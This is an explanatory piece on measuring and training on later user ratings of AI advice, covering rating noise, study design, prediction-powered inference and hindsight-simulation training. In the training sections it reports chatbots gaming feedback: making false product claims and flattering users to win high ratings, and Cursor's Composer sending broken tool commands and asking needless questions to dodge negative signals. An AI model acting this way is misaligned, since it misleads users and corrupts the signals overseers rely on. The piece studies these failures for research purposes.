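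## Designing and analysing a study with repeated ratings

People often change a rating without changing their minds. Someone who gave a chatbot's advice about her promotion a 4 on Monday might give it a 3 on Thursday because she was torn between the two scores all along. Researchers who collect later ratings need to measure this noise, or they will mistake some of it for the effect of reflecting on the advice or using it.

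### How often people repeat their own answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeated their own choices between AI replies (their test-retest agreement). Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, with access to personal information about the participant for only one. Three days later, ten participants compared 75 of the pairs again without seeing their first choices.

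| First choice | Pairs | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 46 | 34 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 17 (58.6%) |
| Both | 75 | 51 (68.0%) |

The other 24 pairs aren't necessarily reversals, because participants could answer "about the same". Strong preferences look more stable than slight ones, but the gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, and all the comparisons came from ten people. The researchers nevertheless dropped the slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model, which left 291 of 673 preferences. The remaining data are probably cleaner, but they contain few of the close calls that a developer needs to know about when choosing between two good advisers.

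The reward model predicted 72.8 per cent of the strong preferences, which the researchers describe as approaching the 73.9 per cent agreement. That agreement isn't a ceiling, though, because it compares two noisy answers with each other. Suppose a person has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability *q* each time. She gives the same answer twice if she is right both times or wrong both times, so

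agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If q is 0.8, agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the overall figure in the table. Agreement of 73.9 per cent corresponds to a q of about 0.85. A model that knew everyone's settled preference could therefore match about 85 per cent of single answers. (This assumes that there are only two possible answers, that all pairs are equally hard and that nobody remembers her first choice.)

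Labelling tasks give similar figures. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to label short texts, for example as offensive or not offensive, and to relabel them two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds agreed with themselves 74.2 per cent of the time, with individuals ranging from 67.5 to 81.5 per cent. The researchers had chosen texts that divided earlier annotators, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary texts.

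Agreement between different people was 66.7 per cent, only 7.5 points lower than people's agreement with themselves. If everyone had the same settled opinions and was equally inconsistent, the two figures would be equal. Much of the apparent disagreement between raters may therefore come from individual raters being inconsistent. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two figures to classify texts. They expected a text to be subjective if raters disagreed with each other but were each consistent, and ambiguous or difficult if raters were also inconsistent. But when two experts labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their labels didn't match this pattern, and the experts often disagreed with each other. Low agreement can show that a rating is unreliable without showing why.

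Researchers rarely check whether people agree with their own earlier ratings. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a collection of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported this. In most of the 56, researchers repeated the question within the same session, when people may remember their first answer. In two of the 56, researchers compared different intervals and found that agreement fell as the interval grew. People may have forgotten their answers or changed their opinions, so a re-test should use the same interval as the study it is meant to inform.

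Scores are noisy too. In an experiment in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), people rated the same film trailers several times, and only 35 per cent gave consistent ratings throughout. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) reports 27 per cent for a similar experiment. The first paper also shows that this noise can reverse the ranking of two recommendation systems when researchers repeat the measurement.

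Asking people to rate the same item again can reduce noise. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) had people re-rate films they had already rated, used the new ratings to clean the old data, and obtained considerably more accurate recommendations. Re-rating everything is impractical, so the researchers also tested re-rating only some of the films. A developer of an AI adviser could likewise have people re-rate a sample of its replies. The second rating has to be a fresh judgment rather than an explanation of the first, because people often defend an answer when asked to explain it, even one they never gave.

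### Why extreme ratings move towards the average

Noise also creates apparent changes of opinion. Suppose 90 users all think a reply deserves a 3, but on any given day a third of them enter 2, a third enter 3 and a third enter 4. If a developer asks the 30 who entered 4 to rate the reply again, they will divide evenly between 2, 3 and 4, and their average will fall from 4 to 3. Likewise, the average for the 30 who entered 2 will rise to 3. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

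Suppose 90 users rate the same advice twice and none of them changes their mind. The average rating is 3 both times, but about 60 users give a different score the second time. Reporting that two-thirds of users revised their rating would be accurate but misleading. It is better to report the average change and compare the number of revisions with the number in a group that had no reason to revise.

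When the overall average and spread stay the same, the expected second rating is

average + r × (first rating − average)

where *r* is the correlation between the two ratings. With an average of 4.0 and a correlation of 0.4, people who first gave a 5 will average 4.4 the second time, and people who gave a 2 will average 3.2. So a team that contacts only users who clicked thumbs up will probably find that they have cooled, even if the advice was excellent. The same thing happens when a team tests twenty versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best first ratings. Part of the winner's lead was probably luck, and its next average will tend to be lower.

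The team can remedy this by following up a random sample of all users, including those who gave low ratings. If it has to concentrate on high ratings, it can select people in the same way from a group that didn't use the advice, and compare how far ratings fall in the two groups.

### An invented study with three groups

The following study and all its numbers are invented. A company has two models, A and B, that advise households on how to cut their food bills. It recruits 600 users and randomly assigns each to one model and one of three equal groups:

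- The no-use group rates the advice from 1 to 5, holds off acting on it for two days, and rates it again.
- The use group rates the advice, follows it for two days, and rates it again.
- The late-only group follows the advice for two days and rates it only then.

Each group has 100 users per model, of whom 80 finish. Their average ratings are as follows.

| Group | Model A, first → later | Model B, first → later |
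|---|---|---|
| No-use | 4.0 → 3.8 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Use | 4.0 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Late-only | 3.0 (later rating only) | 3.7 (later rating only) |

After use, ratings of A fell by 0.7 and ratings of B by 0.1. The simplest analysis is to subtract one change from the other, which gives a fall for A that is 0.6 larger. To estimate the precision of this difference, suppose that individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.2. The average change of 80 people then has a standard error of 1.2/√80 ≈ 0.134. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of √2 × 0.134 ≈ 0.19, so the plausible range for the difference is 0.6 ± 0.37, or 0.23 to 0.97. The company might conclude that using A's advice disappoints people.

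But A's ratings also fell by 0.2 in the no-use group, compared with 0.1 for B. Those users may have noticed gaps in the advice, or taken the second request as a hint that something was wrong. Regression to the mean is an unlikely cause because the company didn't select users by their first ratings. Whatever the cause, using the advice wasn't responsible, so the company should subtract these falls:

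(0.7 − 0.2) − (0.1 − 0.1) = 0.5

This figure combines four averages, so its standard error is √4 × 0.134 ≈ 0.27. With the proper control, the plausible range is −0.03 to 1.03. This includes zero, so the result is no longer clear.

Dropping the control at this point would make the answer look more precise, but only by assuming that the difference between A and B without use is zero. The estimated difference is only 0.1 and could easily be zero, but with a standard error of 0.19 it could also be nearly 0.5.

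The company could have planned for this with a larger sample. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so returning it to 0.19 would take 160 finishers per model in each of the use and no-use groups, twice as many as before. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 would take about 180 in each.

The company can also gain some precision by using a regression instead of subtracting the first rating from the later one. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1 and the changes have a standard deviation of 1.2, the correlation between first and later ratings is only about 0.4, so subtracting the whole first rating adds noise. The regression would predict the later rating from the group, the model and the first rating. It would subtract only about 0.4 of the first rating and reduce the standard error from 0.27 to about 0.22. The company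 has to choose this method before it sees the results, since otherwise it could keep trying methods until one gave a clear answer. Users should also learn their group only after they give the first rating, because someone who knows she will have to follow a plan may read it more carefully.

Some people in the no-use group will use the advice to shop anyway, and some in the use group will ignore it. The company should still analyse everyone as part of the group it assigned them to. Moving people between groups according to what they did would undo the randomisation, because keen users are more likely to act on the advice. The company can ask people on the form what they did, to learn how much the groups' behaviour differed.

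As in the browser study, ratings from the same user aren't independent. Suppose each of 80 users rates ten plans, and two ratings by the same user have a correlation of 0.3. The 800 ratings then carry about as much information as 216 independent ratings, which is 800/(1 + 9 × 0.3).

### What people say without a first rating to remember

The late-only group shows whether giving a first rating affects the later one. People may anchor on their first answer, giving a later rating closer to it because they remember it or want to look consistent. In the invented study, users of A rated it 3.3 after use if they had also rated it before use, and 3.0 if they hadn't. Since first ratings averaged 4.0, anchoring could explain why the use group's later rating was higher.

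The gap of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.17, so it could be due to chance. For B the gap is 0.1 in the same direction, and averaging the two gives 0.2 with a standard error of 0.12. The comparison with the late-only group also can't show that anchoring in particular caused the gap, because people who fill in the first form may read the advice more closely and then use it better. If the late-only ratings had been higher, the more likely explanation would be that the first form had made people more critical.

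The late-only group also shows which adviser people rate more highly after use. It rates A 0.7 points below B, with a standard error of about 0.17, a clear difference. Because the company assigned the models at random, it can compare these ratings directly, without a first rating or a control group. If the company only wants this comparison, a late-only design is the cheapest and the closest to ordinary use, in which few people fill in a form beforehand. The company needs the other two groups to find out whether using the advice caused the difference.

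### People who don't answer again

One user in five didn't finish the invented study. If the missing users resembled the others, their absence would only make the estimates less precise. But users who found A's plan hopeless may have dropped out of the study, in which case A's ratings fell by more than 0.7. Or satisfied users may have seen no reason to come back, in which case the ratings fell by less.

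Because ratings can only run from 1 to 5, the company can calculate the most extreme results the missing ratings could produce. The calculation assumes that the 20 missing users of A in the use group gave an average first rating of 4.0, like everyone else. If they had all given a 1 after two days, the average fall for all 100 users would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.16. If they had all given a 5, it would be 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. For B, the same calculation gives a range from a fall of 0.66 to a rise of 0.14. The simple difference between the models, which was 0.6 among finishers, could therefore be anywhere from −0.30 to 1.30. After subtracting the difference in the no-use group, which also lost people, the range is −1.20 to 2.00, before allowing for sampling error.

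These bounds assume nothing about the missing people, and they show how uncertain even 20 per cent drop-out can make a result. They are also very pessimistic. The company can instead ask how unusual the missing users would have to be to reverse the result. To cancel the simple difference of 0.6, ratings from the missing users of B would have to fall by 2.4 points more than those from the missing users of A, the opposite of what happened among finishers. That is hard to believe, so the company can be fairly confident of the direction of the simple difference, but not of its size.

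A better remedy is to choose some of the missing people at random and try harder to reach them. If the company phones 10 of the 20 missing users of A, and all 10 answer with an average fall of 1.5, it can use that average for all 20. The overall fall is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.86.

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) explains, for online experiments, that the right correction depends on why answers are missing. If they are missing only because the company has not yet contacted a random subset of its users, the answers it has are representative. If users who gave low first ratings reply less often, the company can give their replies more weight. For example, if it gets replies from half of the users whose first rating was 2 and 90 per cent of those whose first rating was 5, it counts each reply from the first group 1/0.5 = 2 times and each from the second 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 times.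 This works only if the company has recorded whatever makes people reply. If users who gave a 5 are less likely to reply after a bad week with the plan, the weights can't correct for that, because the records don't show what kind of week each user had.

Some answers don't exist, because only people who followed a plan can say how well it worked, and one model may persuade more people to follow its plan than the other. Suppose 60 of A's 100 users follow its plan and 45 of them save money, while 90 of B's 100 users follow its plan and 63 of them save money. A looks better among followers, at 75 per cent against 70, but this may be because it convinced only the households that had the most to gain. If nobody else saves money, B looks better among all users, by 63 to 45. Chen's most practical advice is to choose an outcome that exists for everyone, such as whether the household saved money, and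 to include people who didn't follow the plan.

If that is impossible, a method the economist David Lee published in 2009 gives narrower bounds than the worst case. Suppose 80 of A's 100 users and 90 of B's 100 answer the follow-up, and that anyone who would answer after using A would also answer after using B. The company removes the 10 highest ratings of B and compares the rest with A's, then repeats this without the 10 lowest. The two results bound the difference for people who would have answered either way. If 80 users of each model answer, nothing is removed, but the assumption still has to hold, because the missing users may be disappointed ones for A and contented ones for B.

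### Many first ratings and a few later ones

Later ratings are expensive, so most developers will have them for only a small share of users. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. For ratings, the method has three steps, illustrated here again with invented numbers for model A.

1. Predict everyone's later rating. In an older study, the best formula was 2.0 + 0.4 × the first rating. The 10,000 new users of A give first ratings that average 4.00, so the formula predicts an average later rating of 3.60.
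2. Follow up a random sample and measure the error. The company contacts 400 of the users, and all of them reply. Their first ratings average 3.95, so the formula predicts 3.58. Their actual later ratings average 3.28, and the mean error is 3.28 − 3.58 = −0.30.
3. Add the mean error to the prediction for everyone. The estimate is 3.60 − 0.30 = 3.30.

The 400 people in the follow-up gave an average rating of 3.28, but they happened to be slightly stricter than the rest from the start, and the method corrects for that. The formula's error of 0.30 doesn't matter, because we can estimate the average error from a random sample.

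The first ratings help more when they predict the later ones well. With a correlation of 0.4, the 400 follow-ups give about the same precision as 470 would without the first ratings, and the standard error falls only from 0.055 to about 0.051. With a correlation of 0.8, they would give the precision of about 1,040. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the benefit also varied in real data. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. For a question about gene expression, they needed 764 instead of 900. In all their examples, using the predictions without a correction gave a range that missed the true value.

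The company should fit the formula on different people from those it uses to measure the error, because a flexible model can fit the quirks of its own data, which makes its errors look too small. If it has no older study, it can divide the followed-up users into five parts and predict each part with a formula fitted on the other four. It can also use PPI++, a version of the method that gives the predictions less weight when they are poor. If the predictions are useless, the estimate will be roughly the follow-up average.

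The company can give users different chances of being selected for follow-up, but it has to control and record those chances. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami et al., 2023) shows that doing so is enough for valid results even when the predictions are badly biased. A company could follow up one in 10 conversations about health and one in 50 about recipes, then weight the replies by 10 and 50.

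The company shouldn't follow up only the users who joined first. Chen simulated an experiment in which a treatment's effect grew while people were still enrolling. When only the earliest 20 per cent had results, PPI++ underestimated the overall effect by about a third, and its 95 per cent range contained the true value only 57 per cent of the time. With a random 20 per cent, the bias was about 2 per cent and the range contained the true value about as often as it should. The method also needs enough cases of the outcome being counted. If two of the 400 users report serious harm, the usual formula for a plausible range won't be reliable, so the company should read those two conversations.

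### Replacing later ratings with a prediction

Skipping the follow-up would be cheaper still. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions under which researchers can do so. Researchers combine several early results, called surrogates, into a prediction of the long-term result, then compare the treated and untreated groups on that prediction. For a job training programme in California, the paper used the first six quarters to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

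This works only if the early results carry all the information about the treatment's long-term effect. For advice, this means that among users who gave the same first rating, later ratings don't depend on whether they used A or B. The shopping experiment violates this condition. The two chatbots received similar first ratings but very different ratings after the outcome, so a prediction from the first ratings could not have revealed the gap. Adding other early answers, such as what people intend to do, may help, but confirming that the condition holds requires some later ratings for both models.

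Chen gives an example from marketing in which a small violation caused a large error. A retailer sent promotional emails to a random subset of 64,000 customers. The emails raised the share who visited its website from 10.6 to 16.7 per cent, and the share who bought something by about 0.50 percentage points. Among visitors, the share who bought something also rose, from 5.4 to 6.4 per cent. A prediction based on visits missed this rise because it treats all visitors as equally likely to buy, so it estimated an effect of only about 0.37 points. Chen hid a random 80 per cent of the purchase records in each of 500 trials. The prediction's 95 per cent range contained the full-data result in only 7 per cent of the trials. The range from PPI++ contained it in 97 per cent, but PPI++ was only about 3 per cent more precise than using the visible purchases alone.

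A test for disagreement between the two methods detected one in just 11 per cent of those trials. So a company that finds no disagreement hasn't shown that its surrogate is safe to use. When the condition holds, the gain can be large. In simulations with a valid surrogate and results for 5 to 20 per cent of people, using the results alone gave a typical error 2.9 to 5.5 times that of the surrogate method, and 1.3 to 1.5 times that of PPI++. Chen recommends PPI++ as the main analysis, with the surrogate estimate as an additional check.

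A developer who trains a model to raise first ratings is likely to break the condition. Users who gave the old model high first ratings had often received clear, complete advice that also served them well later. But this training rewards anything that raises the first rating, including flattery and false confidence, so a 5 for the new model may no longer indicate such advice.

Suppose the company in the invented example trains A in this way and A's average first rating rises from 4.0 to 4.6. The old formula predicts an average later rating of 2.0 + 0.4 × 4.6 = 3.84, and the old correction of −0.30 lowers this to 3.54, which would be an improvement on 3.30. But when the company follows up a new random sample, the later ratings average only 3.10. The mean error is now −0.74, and the new model's average later rating is lower than the old one's.

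The company has to measure the average error again for every model it trains, using a new follow-up sample each time. Checking that first and later ratings still correlate wouldn't reveal the problem, because users who give the new model a 5 may still rate it higher afterwards than users who give it a 4, even though both groups' later ratings are lower than before.

### What to fix in advance

Before anyone gives a first rating, the people running the study should write down:

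- The question they want to answer. "Which adviser do people rate higher after use?" needs only later ratings, while "Did using the advice change the rating?" needs a no-use group.
- The main measure and the smallest difference that would change their decision. They can still report other measures, but only as exploratory.
- How they will assign people to models and groups, and when participants will learn their group.
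- The interval between ratings, the wording of each question and what people will see the second time. These should be the same for every model, and the first score should stay hidden.
- How they will measure noise, with a re-test at the same interval among people who haven't used the advice.
- How many people must finish, calculated from the standard error of the comparison they will actually report. In the invented study, that is 0.27 and not 0.19.
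- The exact calculation, including how it uses the first rating and how it handles several ratings from one person.
- How they will choose people for follow-up, with a known chance of selection for each, and how they will pursue those who don't reply.
- What they will do about missing answers, including the bounds they will report and how they will count people who never followed the advice.
- The prediction formula, if they use one, and the size of the new follow-up sample for each model.
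- The date on which they will analyse the results. Checking every day and stopping at the first clear difference makes false alarms much more likely.

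## Training AI systems on later judgments

A developer can use later ratings for training as well as for testing. The obvious way is to wait until users have acted on the advice, ask them again, and fit the reward model to their second answers. Liang and colleagues avoided the wait by having a language model simulate what happened after each conversation. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, produced the better of the two chatbots in the shopping experiment.

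### The forecast inside a first rating

If the television buyer gives the chatbot a 5 before she has seen her set at home, her rating is based partly on her expectation that she will own an 8K television. That expectation came from the chatbot, so a chatbot trained to raise her rating can do it by raising her expectations.

Liang and colleagues call the benefit that she expects at this point the foresight value. The hindsight value replaces her forecast with a simulated outcome:

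foresight value = average of EU(s, z, θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z, θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here *s* is the state of the world (including which televisions have 8K), *z* is the buyer's state of mind after the conversation, and *θ* stands for her preferences. EU is the benefit she can expect if the world is in state *s* and she acts on *z*. The formulas differ only in the source of *s*. The first takes it from *b*, her own beliefs, which depend on what the chatbot told her, and the second takes it from *P*, the predictions of a simulator that has information *w*. Researchers can keep the chatbot's claims out of *w* by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

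In the television example, Option B costs $1,010 and has no listed resolution, and Option C costs $1,438 and has 8K. Suppose that one in five sets with no listed resolution has 8K (an invented figure). As in the shopping experiment, an unsuitable set scores −1. Option C scores 1 if it is the cheapest set with 8K, but 1,010/1,438 ≈ 0.70 if Option B also has 8K.

| What the chatbot tells her | What she buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
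|---|---|---|---|
| Option B has 8K | B | 1 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 |
| B's resolution isn't listed, and C has 8K | C | 0.94 | 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94 |

Training on foresight value rewards the false claim, because a buyer who believes it expects a perfect purchase, while training on hindsight value rewards the honest answer. The chatbot's words can change the hindsight value only by changing what the buyer does. Praising Option B more warmly doesn't raise it, because she buys the same television and the simulator gives that television the same chance of having 8K.

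In the actual method, unlike in the formula, the rater sees the conversation, so a charming manner can still raise the rating, but the rater also learns whether the television has 8K.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater who sees further ahead judges the full benefit more accurately. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, a rater who sees *N* steps ahead misjudges the difference between two advisers by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ), for benefits between 0 and 1 at each step. With γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 for *N* = 0, about 3.1 for *N* = 10 and about 0.05 for *N* = 50. The proof covers only errors from consequences the rater doesn't see, not mistakes in the ones the simulator shows.

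### Hindsight simulation step by step

In the experiments, language models played everyone involved:

1. *Set up the case.* A program draws a product and three options, each with a price and eight features that may be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot sees the full list. The customer knows only which feature she needs and, in some cases, the prices.
2. *Hold the conversation.* The customer asks questions and the chatbot answers.
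3. *Simulate the decision.* Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, reasons as the customer and buys one of the options or nothing.
4. *Simulate the outcome.* The customer learns whether her purchase has the required feature. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. In another version, oracle hindsight, she receives the full set of information.
5. *Collect the judgment.* Llama-3.1-70B compares the service in two shops, given both conversations and their outcomes, and picks the more satisfactory one.
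6. *Train the chatbot.* The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons for each task and kept 1,000 more for validation. They trained some chatbots with a reward model and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and makes the preferred conversations more likely than the rejected ones.

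The chatbots trained on immediate feedback went through the same procedure without step 4. The table gives the results for chatbots based on Llama-2-7B, a small model, with satisfaction converted back to a 1–5 scale.

| Training | Average satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 4.94 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 3.82 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 4.90 | −0.51 |
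| DPO, partial hindsight | 3.70 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, because only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero. With hindsight, both measures rose. Simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern. Hindsight training made these small models much less harmful, but they were still not good advisers, since their average utility was 0.18 and perfect advice would earn 1.

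### The test with 200 people

For their experiment with people, Liang and colleagues used chatbots based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. They drew ten shopping cases and assigned ten people to each chatbot in each case. After learning whether the product met the requirement, buyers could keep or return it, which the researchers used to measure regret.

Regret was 64 per cent with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 23 per cent with the one trained on partial hindsight. This is consistent with the hindsight-trained chatbot's higher true utility and higher later ratings, an advantage that did not appear in the first ratings.

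Hindsight training also seems to have made first ratings more informative. People's first ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot correlated with true utility, while those of the other chatbot did not correlate significantly. This makes sense if a buyer's satisfaction depends on what the chatbot tells her, because when its claims are mostly true, a satisfied buyer has usually found a suitable product.

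The statistical tests probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so people who asked the same question in the same case read the same text. The 100 people per chatbot therefore tested replies to only ten cases. The hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across those cases, so the direction of the result is fairly convincing, but the size of the effect could be quite different with other products.

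Training on shopping alone also changed the models' results on unrelated tests. In the TrustLLM tests, average accuracy on questions about made-up information was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight. Sycophancy changed much less. The measure of how far answers shifted with the user's stated preferences was 68.5 per cent for the original model, 70.0 after immediate feedback and 66.7 after hindsight. A chatbot that has learned not to invent product features may therefore still adjust its answers to please users.

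None of the training feedback came from people. To check the AI judge, Liang and colleagues had 30 people compare two shops' chatbots in each of ten cases, and the majority agreed with the AI judge every time. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70 per cent, and the majority votes don't show how divided people were. The researchers don't mention showing these participants an outcome, so the check may not apply to judgments made with hindsight.

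The shopping task also suits the method unusually well because each purchase either has the required feature or lacks it. That makes the outcome easy to simulate and the judgment easy to predict.

### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Other researchers have looked ahead only as far as the next few messages. Raters who compare single replies may prefer a confident answer over a useful clarifying question. To address this, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) scored a question by the answers it led to in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*.

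Suppose four users ask who won the football final, and three mean American football while one means soccer. A direct answer about American football satisfies three of them. If the model asks which sport they mean, each simulated user replies, the model answers, and all four may get what they wanted. The question then scores 4/4 against 3/4 for the direct answer, and the model learns to ask. If the model doesn't know the soccer result, both score 3/4. Ties go to the direct answer, so the model learns not to ask questions when the reply wouldn't help it answer.

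Zhang and colleagues tested this on factual questions for which several people had supplied answers. They measured F1, which is high only when a model gives most of the expected answers and few wrong ones. With Llama-3-8B, F1 was 24.8 for direct answers, 30.9 for a model that always asked a question and had learned from a reward model trained on single replies, and 36.5 for one that learned from simulated next turns. Part of the gain from 30.9 to 36.5 may have come from better information, since the scores for simulated turns used the expected answers, which the reward model didn't have.

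Always asking is tiresome, so the researchers also trained models to choose between asking and answering. The Llama-3 version scored 29.1 and used an average of 1.57 turns instead of 2. The Llama-2-7B version's decisions to ask matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for random choices. It was better at identifying clear questions that it could answer correctly straight away (61.9 per cent compared with 55.4).

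Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations and to writing, coding and mathematics. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

score = task success − penalty for length + interactivity

Task success might be the share of tests that a program passes. The penalty grows with how much the user has to read and write. A language model judges interactivity.

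In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes it immediately and, without asking, strips out common words such as "the". A judge that scores single replies prefers this to a reply that first asks what the user needs. The look-ahead reward is much higher for the question, because the conversation that follows ends with a working program.

In simulations, the trained model solved 16.5 per cent of hard mathematics problems. The base model solved 11.0 per cent, or 12.5 per cent when told to ask questions. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three versions. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model than with the base model, and people took 10.4 per cent less time. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of the base model fell while those of the trained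 model rose.

The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 28 per cent of clear cases, compared with 10 per cent for the base model. In ambiguous cases, it asked 53 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the base model. One participant complained of having to repeat information.

Looking ahead within the conversation helps with the chatbot that recommends the new job before asking what it pays. It doesn't by itself help with the false claim about 8K, because the buyer discovers the problem only after the conversation ends. Participants in the *CollabLLM* study also rated their documents as soon as they finished them, and nobody checked later whether a personal statement had got anyone a job or a place on a course.

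A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which reply deserves the credit, so two later methods assess replies individually. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives each turn its own reward. In a tutoring example, the opening reply, which dealt with an ambiguity, consistently earned the highest reward after the first 20 training steps. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses a simulated user's thoughts and reactions to write coaching notes on individual replies. The notes guide training, but the chatbot never sees them while talking to the user.

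The other weakness is that the simulated user may not behave like a real one. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) trains the simulated user before training the chatbot. It also trains the chatbot on the conversations its own replies produce, and classifies *CollabLLM* as a method that trains on fixed logs.

### Later signals from real users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it trains its Composer model on what users do after receiving an answer. It says it collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the model, turns them into rewards, and can produce a new version about every five hours. An online course by Daily Dose of DS lists two of the signals: whether the user kept or reverted the model's edit, and whether the user's next message sounded like a dissatisfied correction. A user can revert a good edit for unrelated reasons,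 so Cursor uses very large batches to average out the noise.

These signals come slightly later than a first rating, and a programmer may have run the code by then. According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept Composer 1.5's edits more often after this training (+2.28 per cent) and sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups (−3.13 per cent).

The model also learned to game the signals. It sometimes avoided a negative reward by sending broken commands to its tools. It also put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, since a user can't revert an edit that the model never made. Asking too many questions is the opposite of the problem that Zhang and Wu set out to solve, and it shows why a clarifying question should earn a reward only if it leads to a better result. Their rewards meet this condition by scoring the later answer, and the rule on ties removes the benefit of a question that changes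 nothing.

A signal that arrives within hours suits code, which often fails quickly, but it would miss most of the consequences of advice about a job. Cursor also reports that a reward for a whole task can show that something went wrong but is a noisy guide to which step caused it, and that this problem gets worse as tasks get longer. For Composer 2.5, the company added written feedback aimed at particular mistakes. A developer who asks people about advice three months after they received it will have the same difficulty working out which part of it caused a problem.

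### When the simulator is wrong

One objection to simulated hindsight is that the chatbot will learn from the simulator's mistakes. Liang and colleagues reply that these mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so it gains nothing by making false claims more persuasive. They also tested a weaker simulator, replacing Llama-3.1-70B with the chatbot's own small model. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71.

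This reply works for random mistakes but only partly for consistent ones. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that 90 per cent of televisions with no listed resolution have 8K. Recommending Option B then has a simulated hindsight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while recommending Option C has 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 = 0.73. Training will favour Option B, although the true values in our example are −0.6 for Option B and 0.94 for Option C. The chatbot can learn to steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates, even though it can't cause the simulator's mistakes.

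The simulator also has to predict how people behave, and a more capable model isn't necessarily better at that. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested language models that played students with a particular misconception. The simulated students received feedback that addressed their misconception, feedback about a different one, or uninformative feedback. Real students should respond most to the first kind, but the simulated ones responded about equally to all three. They tended to drop the assigned belief and solve the problem again, and models that could already solve it were the least sensitive to the type of feedback. If simulated users accept every correction readily, a chatbot may learn that a brief, vague correction is enough.

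Training medical AI raises the same problem with higher stakes. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained a model in simulated consultations that clinicians mostly judged realistic. But an automatic rater scored the treatment decisions, and the study didn't check those scores against patients' long-term outcomes. A simulated consultation can be realistic even if the simulator is wrong about whether the treatment works.

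*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) concludes that simulated tests can rank models and expose weaknesses, but can't measure how much better one model is than another or identify the cases in which it is better. A developer can still train on simulated outcomes, as long as the final test uses real ones. It also helps to test the chatbot with a different simulator from the one used in training. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to play the users in tests and a separately trained model to play them during training.

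### Advice with no clear outcome

If a simulator showed the woman who asked about the new job a future with a friendly manager or a round of layoffs, her rating would depend mostly on that invented detail. Showing her only one outcome would therefore bring back outcome bias. Instead, the simulator could generate 20 possible futures for each option, and raters could judge the advice against all of them. This would reduce the role of luck, but the simulator would still have to estimate how often new managers are friendly.

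Personal advice also makes it harder to keep the chatbot's words away from the simulator. In the shopping task, a program supplied the facts about the products, so the simulator didn't need the conversation. But the facts about the woman's life are in the conversation, and the chatbot may have influenced how she describes them. By the tenth message she may be calling her current job a dead end because the chatbot did. The developer could give the simulator only what she wrote before the chatbot's first reply. That would leave out anything useful she mentioned later, so the developer could also ask her for the main facts on a short form at the start.

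Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage decisions will need other forms of simulation, and that people with different preferences and attitudes to risk may judge the same outcome differently. For now, the method is easiest to defend for the parts of personal advice that someone can check. A simulator with access to tax rules can show what the signing bonus will be worth after tax, but finding out whether she will be happy in the job requires real follow-up.

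### The cost of waiting

Following up with real people avoids the simulator's mistakes but takes far longer. Liang and colleagues generated a full set of simulated comparisons in just over two days. In the browser study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, people gave both ratings for 39 per cent of conversations, about two days apart. At that rate, collecting 10,000 later ratings would take about 25,600 conversations. For career advice, the wait might be three months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that gave the advice.

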